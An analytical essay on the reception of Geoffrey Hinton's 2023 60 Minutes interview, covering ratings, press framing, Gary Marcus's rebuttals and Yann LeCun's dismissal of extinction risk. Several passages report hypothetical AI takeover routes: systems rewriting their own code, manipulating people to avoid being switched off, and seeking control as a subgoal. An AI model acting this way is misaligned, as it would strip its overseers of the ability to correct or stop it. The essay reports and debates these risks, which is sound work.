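# How researchers and the public received Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 interview on 60 Minutes

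## The broadcast of October 8, 2023, its audience and its first reception

On October 8, 2023, the CBS weekly news magazine 60 Minutes broadcast a thirteen-minute interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. Hinton told correspondent Scott Pelley that AI systems understand, that in five years they may well reason better than people, and that they might one day take over. He had been giving interviews about the dangers of AI since the spring, but this one reached more than nine million television viewers in one evening and provided a short, fixed text that anyone could quote or criticize.

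Hinton, then 75, has spent most of his working life on neural networks, which are software made of layers of simple connected units. Training on data strengthens some connections and weakens others until the network is good at its task. He began in the 1970s at the University of Edinburgh, where he wanted to simulate such a network to study the brain. His doctoral adviser told him to drop the idea before it ruined his career, as Pelley recounts in CBS News's transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). In 1986 Hinton helped establish backpropagation, which sends a network's errors back through its layers and adjusts the connections responsible. That year he also proposed a method for predicting the next word in a sequence, which CBS News, in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, called the foundation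 of today's large language models. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use these models, which are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word.

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Pelley described the award to viewers as the Nobel Prize of computing. LeCun does not share Hinton's fears about AI. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics a year after the broadcast.

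Hinton left Google in May 2023, and PBS News Hour reported in *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* that he left because he was worried about unchecked AI. In his script for 60 Minutes, Pelley described Hinton as recently retired after ten happy years at the company, and did not mention that he had quit partly to speak out.

CBS had already interviewed Hinton once that year, in a conversation aired on March 25, while he was still at Google (CBS, 2023). Brook Silva-Braga asked him what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity", and whether one could put a number on them. Hinton laughed and said they were somewhere between zero and 100 percent, then said it was "not inconceivable". He added that sensible people would try to develop AI so that this did not happen, but that he worried about a political system that needs everybody to be sensible. He had just been talking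 about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons. News articles then repeated the phrase "not inconceivable", often without the rest of the answer.

In late May he went further and signed a one-sentence public statement. *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) quotes its opening words, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". By October, Hinton had twice publicly acknowledged the possibility that AI might kill everyone, once in answer to a direct question and once in writing.

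### What Hinton told Pelley about danger

The 60 Minutes broadcast interspersed Hinton's case with his family history, a short story by a Google chatbot and a riddle about house paint.

Hinton's argument starts from the claim that nobody fully understands AI systems. Pelley found this odd, since people designed them. Hinton answered that people had designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. When the algorithm is applied to data, he said, it produces complicated networks that are good at doing things, but it is unclear exactly how they do them. If that is right, engineers cannot predict what a network will do next simply by looking inside it.

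Pelley then asked about systems that write and run their own computer code. Hinton called this a serious worry and said that one way AI systems might escape control is "by writing their own computer code to modify themselves". He did not explain how this would let them escape, but presumably a system that can rewrite its own program can also remove limits its makers put there.

Pelley raised the obvious objection that people could just turn the systems off if they became malevolent. "They will be able to manipulate people," Hinton replied. He said they would be very good at convincing people because they would have learned from every novel ever written, from Machiavelli and from all the political scheming on record. On this argument, a machine could stay on by persuading people not to turn it off, even if it could not guard the switch itself.

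In the subtitles to 60 Minutes' original video, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, this exchange ends a little after the six-minute mark. The takeover passage comes more than three minutes later, after Hinton has argued that chatbots understand what they write. When Pelley asked for a path forward that ensures safety, Hinton said he could not see one that guarantees it. He said that people usually make mistakes when they first face "something totally novel", and that they can't risk getting AI wrong. Pelley asked why, and Hinton answered, "Well, because they might take over." Asked whether he meant taking over from humanity, Hinton said that was a possibility.

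Pelley then asked why AI systems would want to take over. Hinton did not really answer. He said, "I'm not saying it will happen," and added that it would be great if people could stop the systems from ever wanting to, but that it is not clear they can. Researchers who worry about takeover usually explain the motive through subgoals, which are aims a system adopts because they help it reach the goal it was given. More control is useful for almost any goal, so a system might seek control without anyone having asked it to. The broadcast described self-modification and persuasion as means of a takeover but did not include this explanation of the motive.

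He hedged in other ways too, giving no probability or date for a takeover. The five years he mentioned referred to when machines "may well" reason better than people, not to a takeover. He closed by saying that his main message was "enormous uncertainty about what's gonna happen next". *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, the companion article from CBS News, includes a remark that is missing from the transcript and gentler than anything in it: people should feel "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread".

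Nobody in the interview speaks the word "extinction". The closest thing to it is Pelley's opening line, about whether AI "will save the world or end it", and that is the presenter's narration. Hinton's own phrase was "take over". The two are not the same, since AI systems could gain control that people cannot take back while leaving the people alive. Part of the difference from March lies in the questions: Silva-Braga had asked about wiping out humanity, and Pelley did not. (The transcript that CBS News keeps online belongs to a repeat from 2024, with Hinton's age and some dates brought up to date. The subtitles of the original agree with it closely on the code and the off switch, and the companion article of 2023 has the lines about safety and about the systems' wanting to take over.)

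Much of what Hinton said concerned subjects other than AI takeover. Asked for the risks, he first named "a whole class of people who are unemployed and not valued much". Pelley added others from the rest of their conversation, including fake news, unintended bias in hiring and policing, and robots on the battlefield. Hinton named medicine as a benefit. He said AI was already comparable with radiologists at reading medical images and was designing drugs, and that in this area it would do almost entirely good. He said this potential was why he had no regrets.

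Pelley also told viewers, in his own words, that Hinton wanted three things to happen now: researchers should study AI by experiment, governments should regulate it, and the countries of the world should agree on a treaty against military robots. Only the treaty is specific, and it addresses what armies might do with AI more than what AI might do by itself. Hinton spoke of a possible turning point at which humanity had to decide "whether to develop these things further", but he did not ask anyone to stop developing them.

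### A Sunday after football

CBS extended 60 Minutes to ninety minutes that evening. Its log, *Public Affairs Broadcasts* (2023), lists the special edition from 7:35 to 9:05 p.m., the first of six that autumn. Hinton's interview came first, followed by segments on General Mark Milley, who had just retired as the most senior officer of the American armed forces, and the basketball agent Rich Paul, then a double-length report on 3D-printed houses. CBS chose NASA's plan to print habitats on the moon for the preview that closed the previous week's broadcast.

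Hamas attacked Israel the day before the broadcast. On the morning of the broadcast, the CBS political programme Face the Nation opened with a report from Tel Aviv and went on to the Israeli ambassador and the American secretary of state. None of the four segments on 60 Minutes that evening dealt with the attack. The attack left little chance that Hinton's warning would lead the news on Monday.

The audience was large all the same. TVLine's *Ratings* gave 9.4 million viewers from the early Nielsen count, the most for any non-sports programme that night, and The TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 10/8/23* (2023) gives an updated figure of 9.68 million. 60 Minutes had drawn 6.89 million a week earlier, according to The TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 10/1/23* (2023), and drew 7.3 million a week later, according to Adweek. The edition with Hinton therefore had roughly 40 percent more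 viewers than the one before it and 30 percent more than the one after.

Very little of that can be credited to Hinton, and football is the likelier explanation. On October 8 a game on CBS ran past seven o'clock, and 23.13 million people were watching the network just before 60 Minutes began. The TV Ratings Guide credited the game with lifting the programme. The late game on October 1 was on Fox, and CBS had no second afternoon game on October 15. The October 15 episode drew fewer viewers than Hinton's, although it led with Pelley interviewing President Biden about a war that was eight days old. Among viewers aged 18 to 49, The TV Ratings Guide's *Sunday TV Ratings 10/15/23* (2023) recorded that 60 Minutes lost more than half of its "NFL-assisted rating" that night without a game before it. The season premiere of September 17, which also followed a CBS game in most of the country, drew nearly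 11.4 million viewers by Adweek's count, more than any of the three October episodes.

CBS scheduled the ninety-minute editions for weeks in which it had two afternoon games, so the games were a cause of both the programme's length and the size of its audience.

The figure also has smaller problems. It is an average for the whole edition, so it does not show how many people watched only the first segment or tuned in late for the one on houses. It also leaves out people who recorded the programme, streamed it or watched it in a bar. Online viewing may well have mattered more in the long run, because a clip of one famous scientist is easy to share. Fortune (2023) reported in September that the programme's stories together collected about 15 million views a week on digital platforms, in addition to a television audience that had averaged close to nine million in the previous season. Compared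 with that average, the audience on October 8 was good but not exceptional.

### Which lines the headlines chose

The first articles appeared within three days, and they picked quite different interviews out of the same thirteen minutes.

In the headline of Hogg's article, which Fortune published on October 10, a rogue AI "will learn" to manipulate people so that nobody can turn it off. That is stronger than what Hinton said. Pelley's question had begun with "if", and Hinton had replied that the systems will be *able* to manipulate people. Fortune also added the word "rogue". Hogg called the labour market Hinton's "biggest worry", although Hinton had only named it first. He also credited Hinton with helping to build Google's chatbot Bard, whereas Pelley had said that some of Hinton's research led to chatbots like it. Further down, Hogg quoted the May statement with its "risk of extinction".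 Reading about both on the same page may be one way people came to remember extinction as part of the broadcast.

The University of Toronto, where Hinton is professor emeritus, took a headline from the end of the interview. U of T News published *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023) on October 11. Hinton had been more tentative, saying that people may look back and see this as a kind of turning point. The article also describes him as sounding the alarm about an "existential threat", a phrase that nobody used on air. The label is defensible, because most writers on the subject use "existential risk" to cover a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future as well as extinction, and an AI takeover would be such a loss. But most newspaper readers will take "existential" to mean human extinction.

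CBS itself emphasized the takeover in the title of a video clip, *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly*. Hinton had not offered that condition, and the title is more reassuring than his statement that he could see no path that guarantees safety. Tech Newsday's *Hinton reveals complex realities of AI* (2023) was milder still. It opened with the benefits of AI and listed education, transport and health care, but in the transcript Hinton mentions benefits only in health care.

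Hogg ended by saying that governments seemed to have heard Hinton and others "loud and clear", and pointed to a British summit on AI in November, American plans for safeguards and the European Union's AI Act. All of these were under way before October 8, so they show that the broadcast aired during a policy debate but not that it influenced the debate.

### Welcome, scorn and a few comments

One early welcome from people who followed AI closely came in a newsletter, The AI Daily Brief. Its October 10 issue, *Altman on Rogan; Hinton on 60 Minutes* (2023), recalled that Hinton's departure from Google had been "a big moment for the AI safety conversation" and expected the interview to keep that conversation going. It praised the interview's reach without suggesting that Hinton had said anything new, and immediately added that not everyone thought he was focused on the right problems. It also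 ranked the interview as the day's second story, behind OpenAI head Sam Altman's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast, which it thought had arguably given Altman his widest audience so far.

The University of Toronto's article was also favorable, but the university had its own reasons to welcome its most famous professor's appearance on national television.

Scornful reactions are easier to find, partly because of where people posted them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the claims that companies and researchers make about language models, published the transcript with his own answers inserted. Stephen Downes promptly did the same with Marcus's version in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* Under Marcus's post, one reader called the segment "sensationalist BS" and "Pure fear-mongering!", and hated to think of people with no background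 watching it. Another said they had lost all respect for Hinton as a scientist. A third asked why Pelley had not brought up Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, which is a fair question because Hinton was making new five-year forecasts. These readers subscribe to a sceptic, so their hostility is weak evidence of how viewers in general reacted.

Some commenters did give arguments. One answered the question Hinton had left open by arguing that an intelligent system acts only on the motivation it has, so a machine that decides to harm humanity will do so because "someone will have given it the motivation". The idea of subgoals is a direct objection to this, but Hinton had not mentioned it on air, so the commenter did not have it to answer. Another agreed with Marcus that people misusing faulty and overhyped systems are the more pressing concern, "even if the existential risk cannot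 be completely dismissed". One viewer, who had watched with some discomfort, compared Hinton to a father who is proud of a child that has got into trouble.

The mood was different on a small discussion forum. Under the headline *Godfather of AI tells '60 Minutes' he fears the technology*, one commenter said little about AI and despaired of humans, calling them a species just clever enough to make tools that it is "too cruel, selfish, and short-sighted to be trusted with". Another replied that there is no reason to expect a machine to be selfish like humans, and that a more intelligent system might well handle conflicts better than people do. The first commenter thanked the second for understanding, and the exchange received a handful of votes.

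Comments like these cannot represent public opinion, and a national survey would also have trouble isolating the broadcast's effect. A change between polls taken before and after October 8 could also reflect Altman's appearance on Rogan, the publicity before the British summit and everything else Americans read about AI that autumn, in weeks when most of the news was about a war. To measure the effect of a thirteen-minute interview, a pollster would have had to ask people whether they had seen it, and preferably to have asked the same people about AI beforehand.

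## Gary Marcus's annotated transcript and the dispute over whether chatbots understand

Marcus published his annotated transcript within days of the broadcast. He wrote himself in as a third speaker who interrupts both Pelley and Hinton. Hinton never answers him, and Marcus jokes about this with stage directions such as "More Silence". Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, added himself as a fourth speaker, mostly on Hinton's side. He reprinted Marcus's remarks between his own, so readers can compare the two line by line.

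Marcus and Hinton hardly differed on the dangers of AI. When Hinton said that humanity does not know what it is doing, Marcus tended to agree and saluted him for speaking out. He also accepted that nobody understands in detail how neural networks work, that machines will be good at manipulating people, and that nobody can guarantee safety. He worried much more about people misusing AI than about machines wanting to take over, but wrote that Hinton was right that "we can't fully rule it out either".

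His reasons were different, though. Hinton fears systems that outsmart people. Marcus thought systems writing their own code might escape control for that reason, but also because "they don't really know what it is they are doing". Since an unreliable system with too much authority is dangerous even if it isn't intelligent, Marcus could reject nearly everything Hinton said about the minds of chatbots and still share most of his alarm.

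Marcus denied that machines will soon be more intelligent than people, that chatbots really understand what they write, and that they are intelligent, by which he meant able to reason flexibly and reliably about unfamiliar things. As evidence he listed their errors. One chatbot had produced a false report that Liz Cheney was the new Speaker of the House, elected by a vote of 220 to 215 that never took place. Another could learn that Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Pfeiffer but fail to infer that Mary Pfeiffer is his mother. Marcus called this embarrassing because Hinton had written a classic paper on teaching family relationships to neural networks almost forty years earlier. Downes replied that Marcus had changed the question, and wrote that his own cat understands a lot of things but does not reason very well.

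Several of Marcus's complaints are really about CBS. He wished the interview had "at least acknowledged that there is another side to the argument", and named the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who says common sense for AI is still a moonshot. A reader's list of typing errors, posted under the column, quotes another line, that Pelley "could and should" have pushed. Marcus was right about this. In the CBS News transcript, the sceptical view of chatbots gets one sentence from the narrator and a short paraphrase from Hinton, who calls it crazy, and no other expert speaks.

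### Predicting the next word

Hinton raised the best-known objection himself. He told Pelley that people say chatbots are just doing auto-complete, and he agreed that they only try to predict the next word. But he argued that "you have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately."

Hinton gave no example, but one could be a text that begins "4,817 plus 2,396 makes". Probably nobody has written that sentence before, so a program that reliably continues it correctly has to be able to add. Hinton has also said that training a model to predict the next word "forces" it to understand. *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a critique of his metaphors, objects that this describes adjusting parameters as if it were a mental achievement.

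Marcus answered "False" to Hinton's claim on 60 Minutes that predicting the next word requires understanding. With a big enough database, he wrote, you can do "a half decent job" of prediction by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next. He said he could do this in Ancient Greek without knowing any Greek. He then conceded that large language models don't just look things up. Downes had already objected that the networks use much more than the order of words in similar sentences, which he said is why plagiarism software misses so much of their output. The plagiarism argument is weak, because the software would also miss a program that copied sentences and reworded them.

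Marcus showed that half-decent prediction does not require understanding, but Hinton's claim was that really accurate prediction does. Neither of them established how accurate the chatbots of 2023 were.

Marcus gave a better argument in an interview with Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. He said that neural networks approximate a function without learning it. In 1998 he trained small networks to return whatever number they were given, using only even numbers in binary notation. The networks handled some new even numbers, but he gave odd numbers as an example of what goes wrong when the test differs from the training. Every even number ends in 0 in binary and every odd one in 1, so the networks had never had to produce a final 1. A child who understood the rule could apply it to odd numbers too. If large language models work the same way, they will do well near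 their training data and fail in strange places away from it, however fluent they are.

The dispute is partly about what "understanding" means. Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI's Emerging Power* argues that language models have the functional equivalent of understanding but leaves open whether they have the subjective experience of it. This distinction clarifies some of the dispute but doesn't settle it, because Marcus's main complaint, that chatbots are unreliable, is about function.

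### A riddle, a trillion connections and a pair of baby shoes

Pelley introduced Hinton's house-painting riddle with the words "To prove it". The rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. What should the owner do to have them all white in two years? GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, began answering after a second. Its answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, with a warning that painting the yellow ones white would waste resources and might leave the colour slightly off. Hinton said, "I didn't even think of that!"

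Marcus interrupted the transcript here to accuse both men of confirmation bias, since they had shown a success and none of the failures that Choi, Melanie Mitchell and others had documented. Downes answered that it is remarkable that the systems get anything right. He added that Garry Kasparov surely made some mistakes at chess too, and nobody stopped calling him intelligent.

This is a fair criticism of the programme. One solved riddle shows that GPT-4 could solve a riddle of that kind, but not how often, and viewers did not learn how many others Hinton had tried. But he had devised the riddle himself, which makes simple lookup a less likely explanation. Marcus's own examples are skewed the other way, because people shared them for being failures. Measuring reliability takes a large set of new questions, chosen before anyone has seen the answers.

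Hinton later became a little more careful. In 2025 he gave GPT-4 another riddle for CBS, about a girl called Sally and her three brothers. Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot* (2025) quotes him as saying that he tends to believe the chatbot "even though I should probably be suspicious".

Hinton's argument about connections is more speculative. He said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots know far more than any person. This suggested to him that they have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Marcus objected that the two kinds of connection are not comparable, since the brain has more than a thousand types of neuron and chatbots reproduce none of that variety. He also doubted that chatbots have knowledge, given that one had told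 him Elon Musk died in a car crash. Downes replied that artificial and human neurons are the same sort of thing and that the connections are what matter.

Marcus has the stronger case here, and there is another problem that neither he nor Downes raised. A chatbot is trained on, in Marcus's phrase, "pretty much the entire internet", which is more than anyone could read in a lifetime. So Hinton's numbers may show that a network can store a great deal in few connections, but they do not show that it learns more than a person would from the same text. In a lecture at the University of Toronto later that month, Hinton gave a reason that doesn't depend on counting connections: people can copy a digital system, and the copies can share what they learn.

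Marcus made a mistake about the Bard passage when he faulted the chatbot for using words that 60 Minutes had given it. Pelley says that the program asked Bard, Google's chatbot, to write a story from six words, "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn." He then reads from the result, about a man whose wife could not conceive, and says he is speechless. Marcus was speechless too, because the six words are a very old story sometimes attributed to Hemingway. He called the passage a perfect example of "parroting and theft of intellectual property".

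But the six words were the prompt, as Downes pointed out and the transcript makes clear. Nobody in the exchange showed that Bard had copied its story. A milder complaint still holds, because the six words are so famous that Bard's training data very likely included other people's attempts to expand them, which makes its story poor evidence of invention. Even so, the fault would lie with CBS and not with Hinton, who had nothing to do with the clip. CBS had taken it from one of its own earlier reports.

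### What Marcus's readers objected to

The comments under Marcus's column dwell on one brief exchange. Pelley asked whether AI systems have experiences of their own and can make decisions based on them. Hinton said, "In the same sense as people do, yes," but added that they probably weren't conscious, because they did not have much self-awareness. Marcus called this a contradiction. Downes thought Hinton meant only that networks work in the same way as brains. That reading is hard to sustain given Pelley's question, which was missing from the version Downes was annotating. Downes's other defence, that a fly may have experiences without being conscious in the sense of being aware of itself, is better.

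One reader found "deep conceptual confusion" in Hinton's answer. Another asked whether a conscious ChatGPT would be a new mind each time somebody logs in, or a single mind having millions of chats at once. A third could not say how long such a mind would last, since the program produces one word, stops, and starts again for the next. These are good questions about how to count artificial minds, but they don't bear much on Hinton's warning, since a system could outwit people without experiencing anything.

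Other readers distrusted forecasts in general. One recalled that Marvin Minsky, also a Turing Award winner, expected in 1970 that human-level machines would arrive within three to eight years. Another had repeatedly asked the image generator DALL-E 3 for an arrow pointing left and had always got one pointing right. One reader defended Pelley, saying Marcus was too hard on him because the public has heard for thirty years that neural networks emulate the brain.

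### Hinton's reply in Toronto

Hinton does not seem to have answered the column. He mentioned Marcus by name in the Toronto lecture on October 27, 2023, nineteen days after the broadcast, where he also said that his best guess was that AI systems will take over. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* describes the event, which took place in a 1,730-seat hall. Only the people in the hall could hear the lecture until the institute released the video, which probably explains why the remark about Marcus caused no stir until early 2024.

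The remark concerned the false statements that chatbots make with full confidence, which most people call hallucinations. Hinton preferred "confabulations", because people do the same thing all the time, and he gave Marcus as an example. Marcus says that neural networks understand nothing and merely stitch together text from the web. Hinton said that Marcus believes this "'cause he doesn't understand how they work". The networks, Hinton argued, store no text, only weights, which are the strengths of their connections, so Marcus was himself confabulating by making up a plausible story about something he did not know.

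There is a real argument inside the insult: if making things up ruled out understanding, people would not understand anything either.

In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus replied that people rarely invent things wholesale. ChatGPT had once produced a false claim that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He suspected that it had garbled information about Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus said no human he had met would make that mistake except as a joke, and argued that similar errors can come from very different mechanisms.

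On stored text, Marcus said he had always meant "pastiche" as an analogy, and pointed to the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, which lists a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages of articles. He added that some of the best research on this kind of memorization came from Google, Hinton's former employer. He also complained that Hinton had made him look isolated, although LeCun had made the same argument to Hinton in November.

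Marcus is right about memorization, since a network's weights can encode a newspaper article well enough to reproduce it. But a network that has memorized some passages may still have learned general rules from the rest. Hinton's point about confabulation shows that a system can make things up and still understand, but it gives nobody a reason to trust what the system says. A computer science student who debated Hinton after the lecture remained undecided, and told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that the answer depended on what "understanding" means.

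### The radiologists

Marcus responded to Hinton's new five-year forecast by citing an earlier one. In 2016 Hinton had told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do their job better within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Marcus said in 2023 that machines had replaced "zero" radiologists.

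The forecast's ten years have now passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent since it was made, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Average pay rose 9 percent in a year to $571,000 in 2025, and there were 7,469 open positions in May 2026. Training programmes offered a record 1,478 places in 2026, according to *Match Day 2026* (Radiology Business, 2026).

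Herpfer's growth figure is less reliable than the rest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 31,960 radiologists in May 2023, while Wagedex's *Career Outlook*, which republishes the bureau's data, gives 26,770. But pay and vacancies both indicate that hospitals want more radiologists than they can find.

Downes had already excused Hinton, saying that nobody understands the economics of American health care. He noted that regulators had cleared almost 400 AI programs for radiology by January 2023. In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected AI and radiologists to read most images together.

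This is only partly convincing, because employment figures cannot show how well the software reads scans. Reading images is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes how software today finds abnormalities, measures tumours and moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. Even where it beats a skilled radiologist on average, it makes some mistakes that no human would, according to a Stanford radiologist in Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology*. Marcus made a similar point about Henrietta.

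Still, Hinton's advice in 2016 was about whom to train, and hospitals would be even shorter of staff if medical schools had followed it. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, found the prediction compelling but thought the advice was far from obvious. The advice may even have done some harm, though nobody has shown that it did. The pool of applicants for diagnostic radiology is 15.5 percent smaller than in 2023, according to APDR, the association of the field's programme directors, and one radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she worries about AI hype putting students off. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, concludes from the episode that people should be humble about forecasting which jobs AI will erase. The 600 missing workers in that headline, however, are the technologists who operate the scanners, not radiologists.

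This objection holds, and it most weakens Hinton's warning about mass unemployment, the first risk he named on 60 Minutes. He was too quick to infer from a machine's skill at one task when a profession would end, and his forecast about reasoning is only about how skilled machines will become.

### Reasoning by late 2026

In 2023 Hinton said the models reasoned less well than people, as CBS News reported in its companion article. He also said they might well reason better than people in five years, a forecast that runs until October 2028.

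AI models have already made most of this progress in mathematics. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a gold medal. By late 2026, models had also proved results that mathematicians had left open.

Marcus's description of a program that looks up the most similar sentence cannot explain this, since the olympiad sets new problems every year. His view that machines more intelligent than people were not all that close has also held up poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* made what now looks like the better case before GPT-4 existed. It argued that each generation of models solved problems that the last could not, and that Marcus could not name a kind of reasoning problem that every generation would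 fail.

New proofs by recent models give only limited support to Hinton's claim about next-word prediction. Developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so a new proof does not show what next-word prediction can do by itself.

Marcus's complaint about reliability is more convincing, because solving a hard problem once shows little about how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary work. Radiologists still have to watch for the software's odd mistakes, and Wu warned in September 2026 that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

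## Yann LeCun and other critics of extinction warnings, from autumn 2023

Marcus answered the broadcast line by line, but Hinton's other prominent critics seem to have ignored it. No comment on the interview has turned up from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, or from Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team. The same is true of Melanie Mitchell, Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, three researchers who often criticize claims about language models. LeCun's and Ng's statements that autumn were part of a wider dispute about whether AI could wipe out humanity, which began well before October 8 and intensified about three weeks after that date.

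Some of these critics did attack 60 Minutes, but over a different report, on the programme's April 2023 visit to Google. Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, quotes Bender's objection that "if you create ignorance about the training data", a system's performance will of course be surprising. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team and a different person from Melanie Mitchell, told her followers that there was no mystery in a Google model's command of Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that, according to Google's own paper, Bengali made up 0.026 percent of the training data. Bender and Gebru come up in the argument over Hinton's interview only because Marcus used their phrase "stochastic parrots" in the exchange that Downes reprinted.

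An archive on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, holds dozens of LeCun's posts from about those weeks. They cover open-source software, income inequality in France and the merits of jazz, but not 60 Minutes. The archive may have gaps, so he could have mentioned the interview in passing.

### LeCun's case

LeCun set out his view most fully in an interview with the Financial Times before the British government's AI summit, calling the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous". Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) summarized the interview on October 20, twelve days after the 60 Minutes broadcast. LeCun held this view before Hinton's interview aired. In June, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quoted him calling the threat "preposterously ridiculous".

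He thought the models of 2023 were much less capable than some researchers claimed. They did not understand how the world works, he said, and were "not capable of real reasoning". A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and no car could train itself to do the same. He called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning. Business Insider shortened this to a claim that current models are less intelligent than a cat. A year later LeCun said much the same to the Wall Street Journal, according to TechSpot's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."*

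The remark about reasoning now looks wrong, given the olympiad medals AI models won and the new proofs they produced in 2025 and 2026. The cat comparison holds up better because it was about learning, and people still learn from far fewer examples than models do. But it matters less for safety than LeCun suggested, because a system that needs to read most of the internet to become capable is no less capable once it has done so.

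LeCun also compared regulating advanced AI to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. The United States passed its first federal aviation law in 1926, but it was written for the aircraft of the day. In the archived posts, LeCun favors roughly this approach for AI, supporting safety rules for products and opposing rules for research and development.

LeCun's best-known argument is that "intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," as he told the Financial Times, adding that otherwise Einstein would have been rich and powerful. He had made the argument at least four years before the broadcast. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) attributed the impulse to dominate others to a survival instinct, which he argued AI lacks because it never had to evolve.

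LeCun expected machines to become more intelligent than people in most domains one day. He thought engineers would keep them under control by giving them "moral character", much as governments pass laws for people, and that the machines would be "doing our bidding". This fits poorly with his dismissal of extinction warnings as "preposterous". If safety depends on engineers building in the right character, someone has to work out how to do that and how to check that it worked, and Hinton was asking for this kind of research.

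### Control without a wish to dominate

LeCun's opponents usually reply with the argument from subgoals. They accept that machines have no drive to dominate, but argue that a machine could still seek control because it helps achieve some other goal. Suppose a company tells an AI system to keep the company's website online for a year. The system will do better if it has the administrator's password, and better still if nobody can switch it off or restrict what it does. It would therefore have a reason to seek these things even if it didn't value them for their own sake.

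Hinton's aired answer to Pelley's question about motive did not include this argument, but the New Yorker published it five weeks later. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, Hinton told Rothman (2023) that an effective system must be able to create its own subgoals, and that "there's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control." He added that control need not be physical, citing how Donald Trump could invade the Capitol "with words".

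Rothman had visited Hinton at his island cottage in Ontario, possibly before October 8, and CBS cut its interview to thirteen minutes. Hinton may therefore have explained the motive to Pelley too, in footage that nobody outside CBS has seen.

In the same profile, LeCun answered that he was not scared of AI, that it would be "relatively easy" to align the systems' objectives with people's, and that the desire to dominate "has to do with testosterone". Rothman thought of the spiders at the cottage, which had no wish to dominate but had covered Hinton's windows with webs. Rothman concluded that either man could be right.

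Billy Perrigo, a journalist at TIME, pressed LeCun harder in January 2024. LeCun said that orangutans have no drive to dominate because they are not social animals. Perrigo replied, "That's why humans are the dominant species, not orangutans." LeCun then said that people set the goals of AI systems, that building in a goal to dominate would be "really stupid", and that nobody would buy such a system. His response addresses the fear that somebody will build in a wish to dominate, but not the subgoal argument, in which that wish arises without anyone building it in.

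Still, the subgoal argument shows only that control would be useful to a system, not that the system will seek it. For a small task with a clear end, seizing control would usually be more trouble than it is worth. Developers can also train systems to respect limits. The main disagreement is over how reliable such training can be. In 2023 neither LeCun's confidence nor Hinton's doubt had much evidence behind it, because no system was yet capable enough to test them.

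### Skynet and the bomb

Hinton and LeCun argued publicly on X at the end of October 2023. LeCun asked whether Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, could have taken over if it had been open source, meaning that anyone could obtain and modify it. Hinton answered, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." He added that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys, so it should all be OK. Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* reproduces the exchange, including LeCun's reply that AI "is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities".

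In an earlier post in the archive, LeCun agreed with somebody who was "*really* tired" of comparisons between AI models and nuclear weapons. A week before the exchange, the safety engineer Khlaaf (2023) also complained in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* that such comparisons relied on a "hypothetical and unproven" risk that the language models of the time would soon lead to human-level AI.

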